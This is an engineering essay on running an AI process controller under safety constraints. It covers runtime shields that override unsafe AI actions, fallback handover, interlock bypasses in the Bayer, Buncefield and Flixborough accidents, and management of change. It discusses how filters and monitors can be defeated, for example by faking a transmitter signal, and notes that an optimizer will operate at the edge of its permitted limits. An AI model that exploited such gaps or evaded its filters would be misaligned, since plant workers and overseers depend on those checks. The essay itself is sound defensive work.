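If a level transmitter sticks at 50%, its reading satisfies L ≥ 30 by 20 points even while gas breaks through, because the formula checks the reading rather than the actual liquid level.

*Temporal Logic for System Safety Properties and Hazard Monitoring* (Favarò and Saleh, 2016) writes the missing requirement as a separate formula. It defines a hazard level, such as the height of liquid in a tank divided by the height at which it overflows, and requires that the difference between the actual hazard level and the operator's estimate never exceed a set tolerance. For the separator, this amounts to the condition on LT-101 in A. Engineers can test such a property in a simulation, and *Safety Supervisory Control, Model-Based Hazard Monitoring, and Temporal Logic* (Favaro, 2016) does so for a business jet that overran a runway. On a real plant, no signal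 supplies the actual level, so engineers need substitutes.

One substitute is the second transmitter. Another is a liquid balance, which calculates how the level should change from flow meters on the feed and in the branch to LV-101. They detect different faults:

| Fault | Comparison of LT-101 with LT-102 | Liquid balance |
|---|---|---|
| LT-101 sticks at 50% | Detects it once the level has moved five points | Detects it within seconds if the level changes fast |
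| LT-101 drifts upwards by one point a day | Detects it after about five days | Misses it |
| Water makes both transmitters read high | Misses it | Shows a mismatch, but only when the level moves |
| Both readings saturate at 100% in an overfilled vessel | Misses it | Detects it while the level is still rising |
| Somebody swaps the cables of LT-101 and another vessel's transmitter | Detects it once the two vessels' levels differ by five points | Detects it when either level moves |

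The balance misses slow drift because flow meters have errors too. An error of 1% in a flow of five litres a second looks like a level change of 3.6 points an hour. The program therefore has to restart the balance about every ten minutes, before the error grows beyond 0.6 points, and a drift of one point a day is too small to distinguish from that error. A stuck reading is easier to catch when the vessel is draining at full speed, because it is wrong by three points after 15 seconds.

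Neither check works while the process is steady. A small planned setpoint change, perhaps two points a day, would show whether the right transmitter responds, but the change must be larger for the balance to reveal water.

When two transmitters disagree, the filter can use the lower reading for the low limit and the higher reading for the high limit until somebody finds out which transmitter is wrong. This narrows the operating range somewhat but avoids a guess.

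A trip can also lose much of its reliability without any bypass. Suppose the separator had three trip transmitters, two of which must read low to trip the plant. If each fails unnoticed at a rate of 0.01 a year and technicians test them yearly, the transmitters' share of the PFD is about 0.0001. Suppose one then fails and the SIS removes it from the vote. If the logic now requires both remaining transmitters to read low, their share rises to 0.01, which alone raises the rupture frequency to the target. If either one can trip the plant, their share is only 0.00003. The status signal should therefore show the current voting arrangement as well as the bypasses.

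The shutdown valve has a similar weakness. If XV-102 leaks one litre a second when shut, its position switch still shows "closed", but the level falls from 12% to breakthrough in about six minutes if there is no inflow. Operators can find the leak during a planned shutdown by closing the valve, stopping the feed and watching the level.

### Bayer CropScience, 2008

On 28 August 2008, a vessel called a residue treater exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two employees. The treater removed methomyl, an insecticide, from waste solvent by heating the solvent until the methomyl decomposed, a reaction that releases heat. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), explains the correct startup. Operators first had to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent, circulate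 it and heat it to 135 °C, so that incoming methomyl would decompose at once instead of building up. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut if the liquid was too cold or wasn't circulating.

Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers had left the circulation interlock in bypass after a control system upgrade. At about 4 a.m. an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty, unheated vessel. By the evening the vessel contained an estimated 40% methomyl or more, but the cooler could handle an average of only about 0.5%. The vessel burst at 10:33 p.m.

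The heater could reach only about 130 °C, so some operators had gotten into the habit of bypassing the interlock and letting the reaction supply the last few degrees. The CSB's chairman later told a House hearing that managers and engineers had long known of this. A bypass required a supervisor's password, but supervisors often stayed logged in.

A program could have read the status of the interlocks, because the operators' console displayed it in colour. The constraint "no feed while either interlock is in bypass" would have blocked the feed 18 hours before the explosion. It would also have blocked earlier startups that ended well, and the staff would probably have found a way around it. The plant needed an adequate heater before anyone could enforce the interlock.

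The plant's own hazard study would probably not have led to this constraint. The 2005 HAZOP team assumed that the interlocks stayed active in every operating mode, and so concluded that the vessel needed no further protection.

The heater evidence is more troubling for automatic checks. A hand valve in the steam line was shut, but a flow meter falsely showed steam entering the heater. The temperature was also rising much as the operator expected, because the methomyl and another chemical were decomposing and giving off heat. A program that accepts an assumption because two signals agree would have wrongly accepted that steam was supplying the heat.

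### Buncefield, 2005

According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the two regulators responsible for major hazards, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on the night of 10 December 2005. The tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., and nobody noticed. All three of the tank's alarms used the gauge's reading, so none could sound. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers hadn't fitted the padlock because they thought it was only there to prevent tampering, so the switch didn't work. The tank began to overflow at 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded just after six, injuring more than 40 people.

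The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. It kept sticking after each visit by the maintenance contractor (Howard, 2013, *The Buncefield Incident*). Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they didn't enter the faults in the defect log.

A liquid balance would have detected the stuck gauge. The tank held 6,000 cubic metres, and petrol arrived at a rate of at least 550 cubic metres an hour. If no petrol was leaving the tank, the calculated level would have been 3% of capacity above the reading 20 minutes after the gauge stuck, more than two hours before the overflow. Later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm on this kind of mismatch. But the supervisors had no access to the pipeline's flow data, and they didn't know that the flow had risen to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

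| Assumption | Status signal at the time |
|---|---|
| Bayer: the interlocks are active | Yes, on the operators' console |
| Bayer: the heater receives steam | Yes, but false |
| Bayer: the waste contains little methomyl | None online; laboratory results showed too much upstream, but the startup team didn't act on them |
| Buncefield: the gauge follows the level | None, apart from the flat reading |
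| Buncefield: the high-level switch can act | None for the position of its lever |
| Buncefield: the inflow is known | Not available to the supervisors |

Bayer needed a rule that acted on an existing signal, whereas Buncefield needed new signals. Software alone could not have provided the signal for the lever.

### How common bypasses are

Little public data on bypasses exists. The best-known figure from Kenexis is a calculated benchmark for a plant to compare with its own records. If each of 100 instruments fails once in 20 years and each repair takes 72 hours, the plant should log 360 hours of bypass a year. A much higher total would indicate slower repairs, more failures or bypasses for other reasons. A single instrument would average only 3.6 hours of bypass a year, but each bypass would last 72 hours, well over the separator's 46-hour limit. The plant would have to keep a spare transmitter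 on site or run at low pressure until the repair is complete.

Better data could come from event logs. The Norwegian thesis *Inhibits and Overrides* uses logs from several installations of the oil company Statoil to look for long-lasting bypasses, redundant signals bypassed at the same time, and periods with many bypasses. Most plants with a modern SIS could search their own logs for the same patterns before deciding how often the AI would have to hand over control.

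Accident reports show only that long outages occur. At Buncefield, another busy petrol tank had operated without its high-level switch for at least nine months. When the vessel at Bayer exploded in August, the detector for a highly toxic gas had been faulty since May. The CCPS safety bulletin *An Interlock bypass bites again* shows a furnace tube that ruptured despite a five-minute timer on the bypass, and lists three earlier bulletins on bypass misuse.

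Comparable figures for overdue tests and standing alarms (alarms that stay active for days) are hard to find. These figures matter for the fallbacks because a status that is false for half the year would make the AI controller nearly useless and tempt staff to override it. Norwegian offshore rules require operators to know which safety barriers are impaired. However, *Operational Safety* cites a 2009 survey in which companies didn't use their risk analyses in daily decisions about maintenance and minor modifications.

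### Changes that no signal shows

A technician who wants to keep the plant running can connect a small current source in place of LT-102. At 12 milliamps, the SIS reads 50%, and the trip's status remains "armed" because nobody has used the official bypass. A jumper, which is a wire across two terminals, can fake a switch's signal in the same way. The SIS also can't detect changes made with hand valves and hoses. Bayer's operators regularly attached a temporary steam line to clear a blocked vent, and during the fatal startup they discovered that somebody had left a valve out of a solvent line.

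A liquid balance detects some of these changes. If a hose drains one litre a second from the separator, the level falls 1.2 points a minute faster than the metered flows account for, so a balance with a tolerance of three points detects the leak in under three minutes. It detects the current source when the level changes but the LT-102 reading doesn't.

Permits can serve as signals if they are in a database. The form that Deshpande describes records whether a bypass is in software or is a hard-wired jumper and, for a jumper, the cabinet and terminal. The refinery replaced its paper forms partly because copies in different places could show different statuses. The filter should treat HV-103 as open from when a supervisor issues the permit until an operator records that the valve is locked closed. The permit's expiry shouldn't reset the status, because a permit can expire while the valve is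 still open.

Some people work without a permit, so evidence of a valve's status should also expire. If no operator has inspected HV-103 in the last 12 hours, its status becomes "unknown", and the AI can no longer use setpoints below 50%. Staff can tolerate this restriction, but if every missed inspection shut the plant down, operators would soon tick the box without looking at the valve.

Walk-downs are still needed to find changes that don't affect any measurement. For example, a hose connecting the gas spaces of the two vessels doesn't change the level, flows or pressures while its valve is closed. If someone later opens that valve, high-pressure gas can reach the low-pressure vessel even when XV-102 is shut and the separator is half full of liquid.

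## Checking the constraint set and enforcing it at run time

The separator now has well over a dozen constraints, drawn from HAZOP rows, the SRS, the startup procedure and the rules for bypasses. Even if each one is correct, the AI controller may not be able to satisfy them all at once. Engineers should therefore check the whole set before they build the runtime filter, the conventional program that replaces unsafe AI actions.

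### Contradictions and constraints that cannot fail

A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, finds direct contradictions quickly. Suppose one constraint keeps the separator's setpoint between 40% and 60%, while another, copied from a different vessel, requires at least 65%. No setpoint satisfies both, and many solvers can identify the two conflicting constraints.

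A constraint that can never be violated is harder to notice, because it causes no trouble. For example, "the level reading stays at or below 100%" always holds because LT-101 reads only up to 100%. An "if … then" constraint also always holds if its condition never comes true, for instance because the condition requires at least 100 bar and the transmitter reads only up to 60 bar. To check for this, the engineer uses the solver to look for a record that violates the constraint but fits the transmitter ranges and the plant model. If there is none, the constraint is unnecessary or wrong.

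### Low level against high level

Some conflicts appear only in certain states. Suppose the "less level" row led to a rule that LV-101 stays shut while the shutdown valve XV-102 is closed, so that the vessel doesn't start draining again as soon as an operator resets the trip. The "more level" row led to a rule that LV-101 opens fully at 80%, before liquid enters the gas outlet at 90%. With U for the commanded opening of LV-101 in percent:

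G ( XV-102 closed → U = 0 )

G ( L ≥ 80 → U = 100 )

Now a spurious trip closes XV-102 and blocks the outlet while the feed continues at five litres a second:

| Time | Level | "Less level" rule | "More level" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | LV-101 shut | No requirement |
| 300 s | 80% | LV-101 shut | LV-101 fully open |
| 400 s | 90%, liquid enters the gas outlet | LV-101 shut | LV-101 fully open |

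A solver that looks for one acceptable record misses this conflict, because both rules hold on any day without a trip. The engineer needs to check a stronger property called realizability, which means that for everything the plant might do, the controller has an action that satisfies all the constraints. The check treats the feed and XV-102 as an opponent's moves and only LV-101 as the controller's.

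Giving one rule priority would remove the contradiction but not the hazard, since no liquid can leave through LV-101 while XV-102 is closed. The high-level rule has to shut off the feed instead. The level takes 100 seconds to rise from 80% to 90% at the usual feed rate, but only 33 seconds in a surge of 15 litres a second, so the feed valve must close in less than 33 seconds. If neither the filter nor a separate trip can close the feed valve, the record should list this state as a gap.

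The check also shows that the plant model needs a maximum inflow, which the engineers have to set and justify. The model could allow any inflow from zero upwards when checking for low level, but when checking for high level, an unlimited inflow would overfill the vessel before any valve could close.

Testing is a poor substitute for this check. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot that uses distance sensors to navigate among obstacles. A shield, the usual name for a runtime filter in this field, blocked collisions and stopped the robot from repeating recent actions in the same place. In one setting, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. In another, this never happened in 500 episodes, but the realizability check showed that there were states with no permitted action. The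 researchers acknowledge that the check can also be too strict, because it may reject a set of constraints over a state that the system can't reach.

### Showing the constraints to the people who know the plant

These checks can't show whether the constraints express what the HAZOP team meant. *A Survey of Static Formal Methods for Building Dependable Industrial Automation Systems* (Sinha, Patil and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 123 works. Among the techniques for writing and analysing requirements, only semi-formal ones, such as structured diagrams and sentence templates, had evidence of industrial use. Expecting a HAZOP team to approve pages of temporal logic would be unwise.

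Operators read trends every day, so the engineer can plot the solver's records as trends of level, feed and valve position. The team then judges whether each event could happen and whether it would be dangerous:

| Result of the formal check | Team's judgement | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a constraint | Dangerous | Keeps the constraint |
| Violates a constraint | Harmless | Looks for a wrong number or operating mode |
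| Satisfies all constraints | Dangerous | Looks for a missing constraint |
| Satisfies all constraints | Harmless | Changes nothing |

The third row is the most valuable, so the engineer should also show the team strange records that satisfy every constraint. In one record, the setpoint could rise from 40% to 60% and fall back every 40 minutes, all year. A maintenance technician would probably object that this wears out LV-101, and the team would then add a constraint limiting setpoint changes.

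Records of past incidents include cases that a solver would not generate. The engineer checks the constraints against the plant's own trips and near misses, as with the Texas City data, and notes when the first violation occurs. If an incident violates no constraint, a constraint or a signal is probably missing.

A third test is to plant errors. Someone writes 3% instead of 30%, swaps LT-101 and LT-102, or enters 60 minutes instead of 60 seconds, and the engineer counts how many of these errors the solver and the reviewers catch. The person who plants the errors shouldn't know the checks, because in the test on the ammonia plant the rules found far fewer of the faults that were planted without knowledge of the rules. If the reviewers find eight of ten planted errors and also four real ones, a rough estimate is that there were five real errors and one remains. This assumes that the real errors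 are no harder to find than the planted ones, which is optimistic if the whole team shares a misunderstanding.

### When the filter has to take over

A filter for an AI that only chooses setpoints is simple, because it compares each setpoint with fixed limits. If the AI moves LV-101 directly, the filter must intervene while there is still time to close the valve. Suppose LV-101 needs 12 seconds for a full stroke and LT-101 may read two points too high. In the worst case the valve is wide open, nothing flows in, and the level passes the takeover point just after a check:

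| | 10-second cycle | 60-second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Limit to protect | 30% | 30% |
| Fall before the next check | 2 points | 12 points |
| Fall while LV-101 closes | 2.4 points | 2.4 points |
| Sensor error | 2 points | 2 points |
| Takeover level | 36.4% | 46.4% |

The calculation is slightly cautious because the flow decreases as the valve closes. Cycle time has the largest effect. With a 60-second cycle, the filter would take over at 46.4%, so the AI could never run the separator at 40%. To keep the whole range from 40% to 60% available, the filter must check at least every 28 seconds. If it needs three seconds to find a safe action, it must take over 0.6 points earlier.

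A finer filter would consider the action as well as the level. If LV-101 is half open and the AI's action would leave it there, the level can fall by only one point in ten seconds, and the valve needs only six seconds to close. The filter can then wait until the level falls to 33.6% before intervening. It interferes less but relies on more of the model, including the relation between valve opening and flow.

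### The fallback controller and the SIS

After the filter takes over, a fallback controller has to run the vessel. At the separator, the filter first shuts LV-101 completely, because the conventional level loop might close it too slowly. At the usual feed rate, the level returns to 50% in a little over two minutes. The level loop then takes control, because if LV-101 stayed shut, liquid would reach the gas outlet about nine minutes after the filter took over.

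The AI shouldn't regain control as soon as the level passes 36.4%, because it might reopen LV-101 at once, and the two programs would then move the valve back and forth until it wore out. A reasonable rule is to wait until the level loop has held 50% for ten minutes and to require an operator's consent after a second takeover on the same day. If the filter stops running, a timer outside it should hand control to the level loop.

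This arrangement makes the proof easier. The engineers only have to show that, after one more cycle of the worst possible behaviour, the fallback can still keep the level at or above 30%. They don't have to predict what the AI will do all year. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest approving an AI system for a limited period and switching to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

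The filter acts at 36.4%, well above the trip at 15%, because each trip it prevents is one less demand on the SIS. But it can't count as part of the SIS because it uses the control system's transmitter and valve and fails when they do. The separate trip therefore has to work without relying on the filter.

### Filtering the controller or proving it safe

Engineers could instead try to prove that the AI itself never chooses an unsafe action. This may be feasible for a small, frozen network with three inputs. For larger networks, Kim and colleagues point to serious scaling problems, and the difficulty grows with the number of requirements. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, note that such a proof also requires access to the network's parameters, which a vendor may not disclose. A filter needs only the AI's output and a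 model of the plant, and it remains valid when the vendor retrains the AI.

Training the AI to avoid violations doesn't replace either method. Kim and colleagues trained five robot controllers with an algorithm designed to limit collisions, but collisions still occurred in 5% to 9% of runs.

The filter enforces the constraints but doesn't improve the AI, so an AI that it has to stop every hour still runs the plant badly. Where the AI's network is small enough for a proof, it makes sense to also prove before installation that the filter will seldom have to act. For other controllers, engineers should record every takeover and treat frequent takeovers as a reason to withdraw the AI.

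### Test results for shields

Kim and colleagues tested their shield on five controllers, with 500 runs for each. Four trained controllers collided in 1% to 4% of runs without the shield and in none with it. The fifth had no access to the distance sensors and collided in 78% of runs without the shield. A shield designed only to prevent collisions reduced this to zero, but the robot reached its target in only 40% of runs because it often moved back and forth until time ran out. With the rule against repeated actions and a program that chose the safe action closest to the one the controller had chosen, the robot reached its target in 69% of runs. About 1% of runs ended in a collision, which the researchers attribute to obstacles between the sensor beams.

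Corsi and colleagues studied constraints that change during operation. Their method computes one shield for each elementary constraint in advance and combines the relevant ones when needed. Two shields that are safe separately can leave no permitted action when combined, as with the two level rules at the separator, so the method also removes every action that leads to such a dead end. In 70 simulated navigation problems, each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch, but the robot sometimes got stuck.

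The separator could use the same method. Its six monitored assumptions can each be true or false, which gives 64 combinations, but engineers would need to prepare only six elementary shields. When the constraint set changes, Corsi and colleagues' method keeps the old shield in force until the system is in a state that the new one can handle. If technicians want to bypass the trip while the level is 42%, the SIS should block the bypass until the level reaches the 60% required during a bypass, which takes three minutes with LV-101 shut. This works for a planned bypass, but if the trip fails without warning, the plant is outside the new limits for those three minutes whatever the filter does. Corsi and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming that obstacles don't move.

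Deadlines are harder to guarantee than fixed limits. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) simulated a robot that had to visit one of two moving chargers within every 90 time steps while it learned another task. The robot met this constraint, which was meant to be hard, 99.56% of the time, and a more complicated one 95.2% of the time. When it couldn't move fast enough, the program relaxed the constraint and the robot arrived late. The paper proves a bound on the delay, but the bound depends on how far the program had to relax the constraint, so it isn't known in advance. At the AI's 30% limit, closing LV-101 ten seconds late would lower the level by a harmless two points, but if the trip were ten seconds late with the bypass open, the delay would use up the whole margin before gas breaks through.

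In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a shield under conditions that its model didn't cover. An AI controlled the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter and had to hold a given airspeed at the end of each run. The shield predicted the speed and added an error band based on the size of earlier prediction errors. Under normal conditions, every run met the requirement with or without a shield. The researchers then switched to a different aerodynamic model, limited the throttle, added noise and delay, and narrowed the permitted speed range:

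| Controller under strong stress | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 12 of 20 |
| AI with a simple limit on throttle changes | 15 of 20 |
| AI with the predicting shield | 19 of 20 |

The difference between 15 and 19 could easily be due to chance. The shield also slowed the controller's response to a new target speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds. When no throttle setting was good enough, the shield chose the least bad one, but a process plant needs a defined fallback for that case.

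All four studies simulated robots or an aircraft engine. None tested a chemical process, where long delays and dozens of connected loops would make it harder to model the process and find safe actions. The studies support the use of filters in general but provide no failure rate that an engineer could enter in a LOPA.

### A guarantee relative to the model

The filter guarantees the 30% limit only if the separator behaves like its model, and it covers only hazards that someone has written down. An optimizer will operate wherever the reward is highest within the permitted range, so if a low level is profitable, an AI that moves LV-101 will hold the level just above 36.4%. From there, a disturbance of 22 points is enough to reach the trip, compared with 35 points from 50%. The AI would also be relying constantly on the two-point allowance for sensor error, which was meant for rare cases.

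Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the criticism that the world may be too complex to model. One of their replies is that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This works well for the separator's feed, because the proof for low level covers every possible inflow, but less well for the hand valve HV-103. The realizability check fails if the model allows this valve to be open at any time, so the guarantee still depends on the valve being closed. The model also can't include uncertainty about something nobody has thought of, such as water in the liquid.

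They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This may apply to far more capable systems, but it doesn't help here, because draining a separator takes no planning and a badly trained controller can do it by accident.

Dalrymple and colleagues' most convincing reply for process plants is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit. The year of trouble-free operation at Yokkaichi also depended on conditions that might change, but a test record doesn't list them. The separator's constraints have a list of assumptions, each with a status signal and a fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that disables the AI when the model appears to be wrong. The separator's liquid balance could serve as this monitor.

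Water in the liquid can make the assumptions false without anyone noticing. If the vessel fills with water, the actual level is 25.5% when the reading is 36.4% and the filter takes over, so the level is already below the guaranteed limit of 30%. In the worst case, it falls to about 21% before LV-101 has closed. This is nine points below the limit but still 16 points above breakthrough. The vessel is safe because the engineers chose a limit far from the hazard, and a proof about the 30% limit could not have helped them decide how far away it needed to be.

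The replies are weaker on optimization. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing after that. The separator's constraints meet this condition, but the reward for profit has no maximum, so the AI still has a reason to operate close to the limits. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. That would be useful in the trend reviews, provided that the HAZOP team decides which specification is right.

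For the separator, keeping the setpoint at or above 50% leaves the optimizer little freedom, and the filter rarely has to act. On a unit where dozens of variables interact, engineers can't find the profitable extremes of the allowed operating region by hand. They should instead train an optimizer against the constraints in a simulator and show the HAZOP team the operating points it settles on before it controls the plant.

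## Keeping the specification current when the plant changes

The separator's runtime filter takes over at a level of 36.4% because at most ten litres a second can leave through the level valve, LV-101. A technician can make that flow figure wrong by fitting a different part in the valve. The filter would still use 36.4%, and every formal check would still pass, because the checks also rely on the old flow figure. Plants guard against this with management of change, a formal review before anyone alters the plant, its limits or its procedures.

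### What counts as a change

The US workplace safety rule in the eCFR requires written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. Before each change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and what authorization it needs. The employer must also train the affected workers before startup and update the documented safety information. The Environmental Protection Agency's version, *Management of change* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), uses nearly the same words.

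The workplace rule doesn't specify who must sign. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, describes good practice as a series of approvals in a database that accepts signatures only from people with the right competence. The final decision goes to a manager whose rank matches the remaining risk. For LV-101, the signatures could come from an instrument engineer, a process engineer, the specialist responsible for the SRS and the operations manager.

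A "replacement in kind" needs no such review. The rule defines it as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification", so the exemption depends on what the specification contains. The valve's trim, for example, is the plug and seat that determine how much liquid passes. A new trim of the same size is a replacement in kind, but a larger one should need a review. If the specification gives only the valve's body size and material, the larger trim satisfies it too and would be exempt. Engineers should therefore add every number that a constraint relies on to the specification of the part that determines it. For LV-101, that number is the maximum flow of ten litres a second.

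A qualified team must update and revalidate the plant's hazard analysis, often a HAZOP, at least every five years. This can reveal the combined effect of many small changes that each passed their own review. But if the vendor of an AI controller updates it every six months, ten versions will run in those five years.

### A larger trim in the level valve

Suppose surges of 15 litres a second often raise the separator's level, and engineers want a larger trim so that LV-101 can pass the whole surge. With the valve wide open and no inflow, the level then falls by 0.3% a second instead of 0.2%:

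| Quantity | Old trim | New trim |
|---|---|---|
| Process safety time from 50% | 225 s | 150 s |
| Time from alarm to trip | 75 s | 50 s |
| Filter's takeover level, 10-second cycle | 36.4% | 38.6% |
| Lowest level after a trip | 12% | 10.5% |
| Lowest level after a trip, bypass open | 9% | 7.5% |
| Gas flow through LV-101 after breakthrough | Old value | About 1.5 times the old value |

The takeover level matters if the AI moves LV-101 directly. The level can now fall by 3 points before the next check and by another 3.6 points while the valve closes. If nobody updated the filter, the level could drop to 27.8%. This would do no harm by itself, but the guaranteed minimum of 30% would no longer hold.

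The trip still works, since liquid covers the outlet even at a level of 7.5%. But this level is below the safe operating limit of 8%, so the engineers should raise the trip point to 16% or find a faster shutdown valve.

The relief valve on the low-pressure vessel has to pass all the gas that comes through LV-101 once the liquid has run out. If engineers originally chose it with 20% spare capacity, it is now too small, and the LOPA can no longer give it credit. With only the trip left to prevent a rupture after the level loop fails, the result is:

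0.1 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ ruptures a year

This is 50 times the target, which makes it by far the most serious effect of the new trim.

### Following the links from the trim

A program can find these effects if the plant's records contain links between the numbers:

```
LV-101 trim → outflow  → process safety time     → HAZOP row
LV-101 trim → outflow  → filter takeover level
LV-101 trim → outflow  → lowest level after trip → SRS
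LV-101 trim → gas flow → relief calculation      → LOPA
```

*Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (2026), a paper on software projects, defines the impact of changing an item v as everything within h links of it:

Impact(v, h) = { u : dist(v, u) ≤ h }

With h = 2, the search from the trim reaches the three level calculations and the relief calculation, but reaching the HAZOP row, the SRS and the LOPA requires h = 3. A very large h could flag half the plant, so it seems better to follow each path until a recalculated number stays the same.

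The first three paths can be found from the constraint records, because each record links to its drawing, its HAZOP row and the assumption that at most ten litres a second can leave through the valve. Someone writing the level constraints would have no reason to mention the relief calculation, which may be an old document by a different engineer. US employers must document the design basis of their relief systems, but the rule doesn't require a link to the valve that determines the gas flow. If nobody has added that link, the search returns only the first three effects, and the results look complete even though they omit the relief calculation.

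The method in the same paper also searches for missing links, such as a requirement that no component implements. A plant could require every layer credited in the LOPA to link to a supporting calculation, and every relief calculation to link to the part that sets the relief flow. The separator's relief valve would then fail the check before anyone changed the trim.

Links also need to be specific, because a constraint linked to the whole P&ID is flagged as out of date whenever somebody moves a label on the drawing. *Model management to support systems engineering workflows using ontology-based knowledge graphs* (2025) links individual elements, such as a parameter in a simulation model and the requirement it belongs to. *Ontology-supported Design Parameter Management for Change Impact Analysis* (2026) adds expert knowledge about how design parameters relate to requirements. If the link records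 that gas flow is proportional to the trim's capacity, a program can calculate the 50% increase rather than just report a possible change.

The closest test on process data used Schweidtmann's ammonia plant, a design produced by AI agents and containing planted faults. His platform stores a fingerprint of each calculated value's inputs and marks the value as out of date when they change. He made five engineering changes and ran the checks once after each. The checks reached 13 of 22 affected files when he renamed a pump, but only 5 of 161 when he raised the plant's capacity by 20%, partly because they stop at the first broken layer until somebody repairs it. An AI session listed the affected files and no engineer checked the lists, so these proportions are rough.

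An AI agent then tried to carry the capacity increase through the whole design. It changed 128 of the 161 files but resized no pipes, and it reported that 36 lines exceeded their design velocity. The checks still reported no errors, because no rule compared flow with pipe size. The separator may likewise have no rule that compares gas flow with the relief valve's capacity.

### Flixborough and later failures

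A modification can also bypass the records entirely. On 1 June 1974, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. According to the court of inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), workers had found a crack in one of six connected reactors on 27 March. The next day, managers decided to remove that reactor and connect its neighbours with a pipe, which was ready by the following evening.

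The openings were 28 inches wide and at different heights, but the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches, so workers welded three lengths into a bent pipe between two flexible joints. The engineers checked only that the pipe would carry the flow and that a straight pipe would withstand the pressure. Nobody calculated the sideways forces on the joints or consulted the joint manufacturer's guide, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The company had no works engineer at the time, and none of its senior staff recognised the problem.

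The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* reports that the joints were likely to fail at 10.3 to 10.4 bar. The relief valves were set to open at 11.0 bar, so the pipe had removed their protection without any change to the valves. A constraint based on their setting would have remained satisfied while the joints failed. Links could not have revealed the problem either, because the modification had no file to link to. The court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant.

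The crack formed because staff had earlier sprayed cooling water on small leaks, and nitrate in the water had corroded the steel. Nobody had treated the spraying as a change to the plant.

Regulators still find similar gaps. JRC's *Management of Change*, a set of inspection criteria from the European Commission's research centre, lists common failings that include leaving temporary changes, procedures and staffing out of the change process. Changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the control-system incidents in HSE's old sample. CSB's *Management of Change* argues that reviews should also cover deviations from normal operation. The two 1998 incidents it describes killed six people at a refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and injured four at a plant in Baltimore, according to EHS Today's *CSB Bulletin Says 'Managing Change' Is Essential to Safety*. By the same logic, an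 AI controller should trigger a review when it moves the process into conditions the plant has never run in, even if every constraint holds.

Reviewing a change helps only if somebody acts on the findings. Safety+Health's *Safety board urges chemical industry to follow through on corrective actions* describes a Honeywell plant in Geismar, Louisiana, that had known since 2007 that a gasket material was prone to corrosion. The plant carried out management-of-change evaluations, but a corroded gasket later failed during a startup, killing a worker. Such cases don't show what share of changes escapes review, because nobody investigates changes that cause no accident.

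### From approval to installation

Schweidtmann and Demeyer (2026), in *Engineering process plants as code in the age of agentic AI*, propose keeping a plant's engineering data in text files under version control. Demeyer's company develops software for this kind of work. Git, the usual program for version control, records who changed what and why, and lets engineers prepare a change on a separate branch while the approved version stays in force. For the trim, an engineer would enter 15 litres a second on a branch. A program would then mark the dependent numbers as out of date, recalculate them and recheck the whole constraint set. The reviewers would see a short list of changed numbers.

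Two changes can each be safe alone but unsafe to combine without another check. Suppose another engineer lengthens the filter's cycle from 10 to 20 seconds. The takeover level is 38.4% with the new cycle and old trim, and 38.6% with the old cycle and new trim, so the AI can still run the separator at 40% in either case. With both changes, the level is 41.6%, and the AI can no longer use 40%. Git will merge the changes without detecting this problem, so the checks have to run again on the merged version.

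Schweidtmann and Demeyer point out that software teams can often undo a faulty release within minutes, but a wrongly specified vessel may already have been built. The order of installation therefore matters. A takeover level of 38.6% is safe with either trim, so the engineers should load it into the filter before technicians open the valve to change the trim. If they later return to the smaller trim, they should fit it before lowering the takeover level.

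The AI should have less authority while a constraint that applies to the running plant is out of date. At the separator, the conventional level loop would take over at 50%. A work permit for LV-101 should trigger this, but a draft on a branch shouldn't. If drafts did, every proposal would switch the AI off, and staff would soon disable the rule.

Reducing the AI's authority doesn't solve the problem with the relief valve, because the level loop can drain the separator too. The plant must not restart at full pressure until engineers have fitted a larger relief valve or restricted LV-101. US employers must conduct a pre-startup safety review after any modification that changes the documented safety information. This review is a good time to confirm that the filter uses the right version of the constraints.

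Suppose the larger relief valve takes six weeks to arrive. Until then, a mechanical stop that keeps LV-101 at most two thirds open would limit the liquid and gas flows to their old values. The record of this temporary change needs an expiry date. When that date passes, the AI should lose authority and the operations manager should get a notice, but the temporary constraints must stay in force until somebody confirms that the new relief valve is in place. AIChE describes a temporary installation at a pump that was left in place after it was no longer needed and may have missed inspections because people forgot about it. Mundy recommends that managers track the number of overdue temporary changes.

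### Changes to the AI controller

The US rule's paragraph on changes mentions neither software nor AI. A controller probably counts as "technology" or "equipment", but a plant should state in its own procedure that changes to the AI need a review:

| Change to the AI | What may no longer hold | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
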